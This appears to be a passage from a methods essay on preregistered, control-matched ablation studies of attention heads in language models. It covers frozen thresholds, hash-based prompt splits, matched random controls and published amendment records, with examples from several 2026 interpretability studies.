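The study ranked the heads by their attention to the right colour, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and fixed its selection of eight before a final test on 256 new prompts. Each stage used separate prompts. The study selected the heads whose effects had the highest lower confidence bounds, with at most two per layer. The final test compared them with eight control heads that had low copying scores and matched them on layer, key-value group, attention and output size, but not on effect.

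| Replacement for the heads' outputs | Fall in score, selected heads | Fall in score, controls | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 3.454 | 0.170 | 3.284 (3.053 to 3.520) |
| Zeros | 4.080 | 0.528 | 3.552 (3.306 to 3.801) |

Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages tripled the controls' effect, as a more disruptive ablation should. The difference between the selected heads' effect and the controls' barely changed, so the ratio between them fell from 20 to eight.

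Because the controls were fixed in advance, nobody could swap them for easier ones after seeing the result. But there is only one control set, so the rank p-value cannot be lower than 1/2. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of controls. Restricting the controls to heads with low copying scores also made them easier to beat. The candidates' lead over the controls is so large that drawing more control sets would probably not reverse it, but could change its size considerably.

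The study also fixed its stopping rule in advance. The first version required Qwen to choose the right colour on at least 95 per cent of prompts. Qwen reached only 93 per cent, so the run ended before anyone examined attention or ablated a head. The second version used new prompts and kept the 85 per cent on which Qwen already preferred the right colour by a clear margin. The threshold stayed the same, but the claim now covers only prompts that the model gets right.

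The protocol was in a private version-control record. *ObserverBench* states that this documents the order of events but is not independent preregistration, which would make the plan public before the results. Readers cannot check whether a private record is complete.

### What frozen rules have rejected

Preregistration is still uncommon in interpretability, but several studies from 2026 fixed numerical thresholds in advance and then missed some of them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that such thresholds are useful mainly because a researcher who misses one cannot quietly replace the claim with a weaker one.

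Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied what makes language models write the wrong sign, plus or minus, partway through a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set thresholds, and froze both before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of their 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

One prediction was that subtracting a particular direction from the model's internal vector would reverse the sign. In one of the two tasks, this worked on 13 of 14 held-out errors in Llama-3.3-70B, while random directions had no effect. In Phi-4, the same intervention changed almost nothing, although the layers that write the sign were just as easy to find. When Agarwal and colleagues later pooled all the cases, another Phi-4 layer stood out, but they did not add it because they had already frozen the list of targets.

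In Eftekharizadeh's search for components, the most important ones had 2.42 times the effect of random ones on one group of questions. On a separate group the ratio was 1.85, just below the frozen rule's minimum of 2.0. Without that fixed threshold, 1.85 could easily have passed for a successful replication. The components clearly failed a second requirement, because the size of their effect relative to its variability was 0.57 and the rule required 2.0.

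*HiPACE* (2026), a study of sparse-autoencoder features, predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower. Nine variants across different formulas, layers and models gave correlations from −0.35 to +0.49. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), two openly available models failed a preregistered test of how well they score explanations of neurons. Both did worse than GPT-4 and no better than they did with shuffled inputs. *Characterize Then Distill* reports that its preregistered test found no improvement from training in decisions that depend on evidence in the record.

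A rule fixed in advance can still be misleading. Mahale had committed to a comparison that pooled circuits of all sizes, and it proved misleading. Mahale reported it anyway, along with a comparison at equal sizes, and explained why the two disagreed. Readers can therefore see which analysis came first and judge the second on its merits.

### A worked protocol

A complete protocol can build on the earlier example of a model with 1,000 heads. Suppose the model has 25 layers of 40 heads, and the researcher wants to find heads that copy words. As before, about 61 heads pass the discovery screen and about ten of those replicate.

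| Choice | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ablating the candidates harms copying more than ablating comparable heads does, and more than it harms other tasks |
| Measurement | Mean ablation; fall in logit difference as a share of the intact model's |
| Prompts | Sort by hash; the first 500 for discovery, the next 500 for replication, the next 2,000 for the final test |
| Candidate list | Heads with a significant effect at the 5 per cent level in both discovery and replication |
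| Random controls | 99 different sets from the 939 heads that failed discovery |
| Matching | Same number of heads per layer, and the same half of the layer by output size on ordinary text |
| Seed | Pool sorted by layer and head number; stated generator, software version and seed |
| Non-replicated controls | All 51 or so heads that passed discovery and failed replication |
| Wrong targets | Continuing "Monday Tuesday Wednesday" (similar); naming a country's capital (distant); 2,000 prompts each |

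A hash function turns each prompt into a number that looks random but is always the same for that prompt. Assigning prompts to sets by hash therefore stops the researcher from putting convenient prompts into one set. *ObserverBench* and Eftekharizadeh used hashes to select or divide their data.

The survival rule has three conditions:

1. When the researcher ablates the whole list together, at most four of the 99 random sets harm copying as much.
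2. For each wrong target, at most four of the 99 sets have as large a difference between the harm to copying and the harm to the wrong target.
3. Ablated alone, a head harms copying significantly more than the average non-replicated control does, and significantly more than it harms either wrong target.

A head survives if the list meets the first two conditions and the head meets the third. If the list fails either condition, heads that meet the third are leads for a new study. The third condition uses the average because about 9 per cent of the non-replicated controls are probably real copying heads, so a rule that used the maximum would reject most real candidates. Under the protocol, a test does not count if, for example, the intact model gets fewer than 80 per cent of a task's prompts right.

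Before freezing the protocol, the researcher should test it on the replication prompts. Heads already known to copy words should pass. About five of 100 random lists of ten heads, with the same number per layer, should meet the first condition. If known heads fail, or if far more than five random lists pass, the researcher can still change the rule, because nobody has used the final prompts yet.

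The researcher then publishes the protocol, the candidate list and the 99 control sets with a public time stamp, and runs the final test once. *Before the Choice* (2026) protected its test more strictly than most. It recorded the model's activations on 4,800 test cases and stored them separately from the answers. After checking the files' hashes, it opened the files for a single 30-second analysis, without retraining or changing thresholds.

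Amendments to the plan are sometimes unavoidable. *HiPACE* had to switch models because the original model required a licence, and Mahale found that one of seven published search methods crashed on every run. Mahale excluded that method instead of repairing it, and recorded departures from the plan in a dated file that allowed additions but no deletions. Each entry stated whether Mahale made the decision before or after seeing the result it affected.

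A reasonable rule is that changes made before anyone opens the final data become part of the protocol. If the analysis changes after that, the report should include both the original and the new version, with the new one labeled. If a programming error makes the original meaningless, the researcher should correct it, publish both versions and repeat the test on new prompts if possible. If the final test fails, the researcher should not try another selection method on the same prompts. Eftekharizadeh points out that trying one method after another until something works is itself a search, so the eventual success is not evidence.

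**The published record** should include:

- the frozen protocol, with its time stamp and amendments;
- every head's effect in discovery, and the effects of all 61 heads in replication and the final test;
- the 99 control sets and the score of each, not only their average;
- the results on both wrong targets, including failures;
- the tests that could not run, and why;
- the code, seeds and software versions.

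*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a useful table that labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or a later addition whose rule was fixed before its result. One preregistered result is reported as "unclear" because the gain was 6.4 points against a threshold of 8.25, and another as "unscorable" because the test failed its own sanity check.

### Cost and lost candidates

One objection to such a protocol is that it takes too much computing. The final test requires 100 group ablations and 61 single-head ablations on each of three tasks, or 483 in total. With 2,000 prompts per ablation, the model has to process 966,000 prompts, about twice the 500,000 that the discovery screen needs. Researchers with enough computing to ablate every head in the screen can also run this test, but it is a larger burden for those who screened the heads by attention or a fast approximation.

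Controls take very little time to run on small models. If ablating five heads together takes no longer than ablating one, testing 250 control sets as groups would have added less than six minutes to Huang's study.

The more serious objection is that strict rules discard real heads. In the example, about 7.2 of the ten or so candidates really copy words. With 500 final prompts, about 3.8 of these would significantly exceed the average non-replicated control. With 2,000 prompts, about 6.9 would, while the expected number of useless survivors is below 0.1. The larger final test is practical because it requires far fewer ablations than the screen. Requiring significantly less harm to both wrong targets reduces the real survivors to roughly five or six.

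Some heads that contribute to a behavior will fail their controls even when researchers test more prompts. A head that serves both copying and a wrong target will fail however precisely the researcher measures it, and a head with a backup may fail too. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed control as "not established" rather than as proof that the component plays no part. Publishing the failed candidates with their effects lets other researchers retest them on new data.
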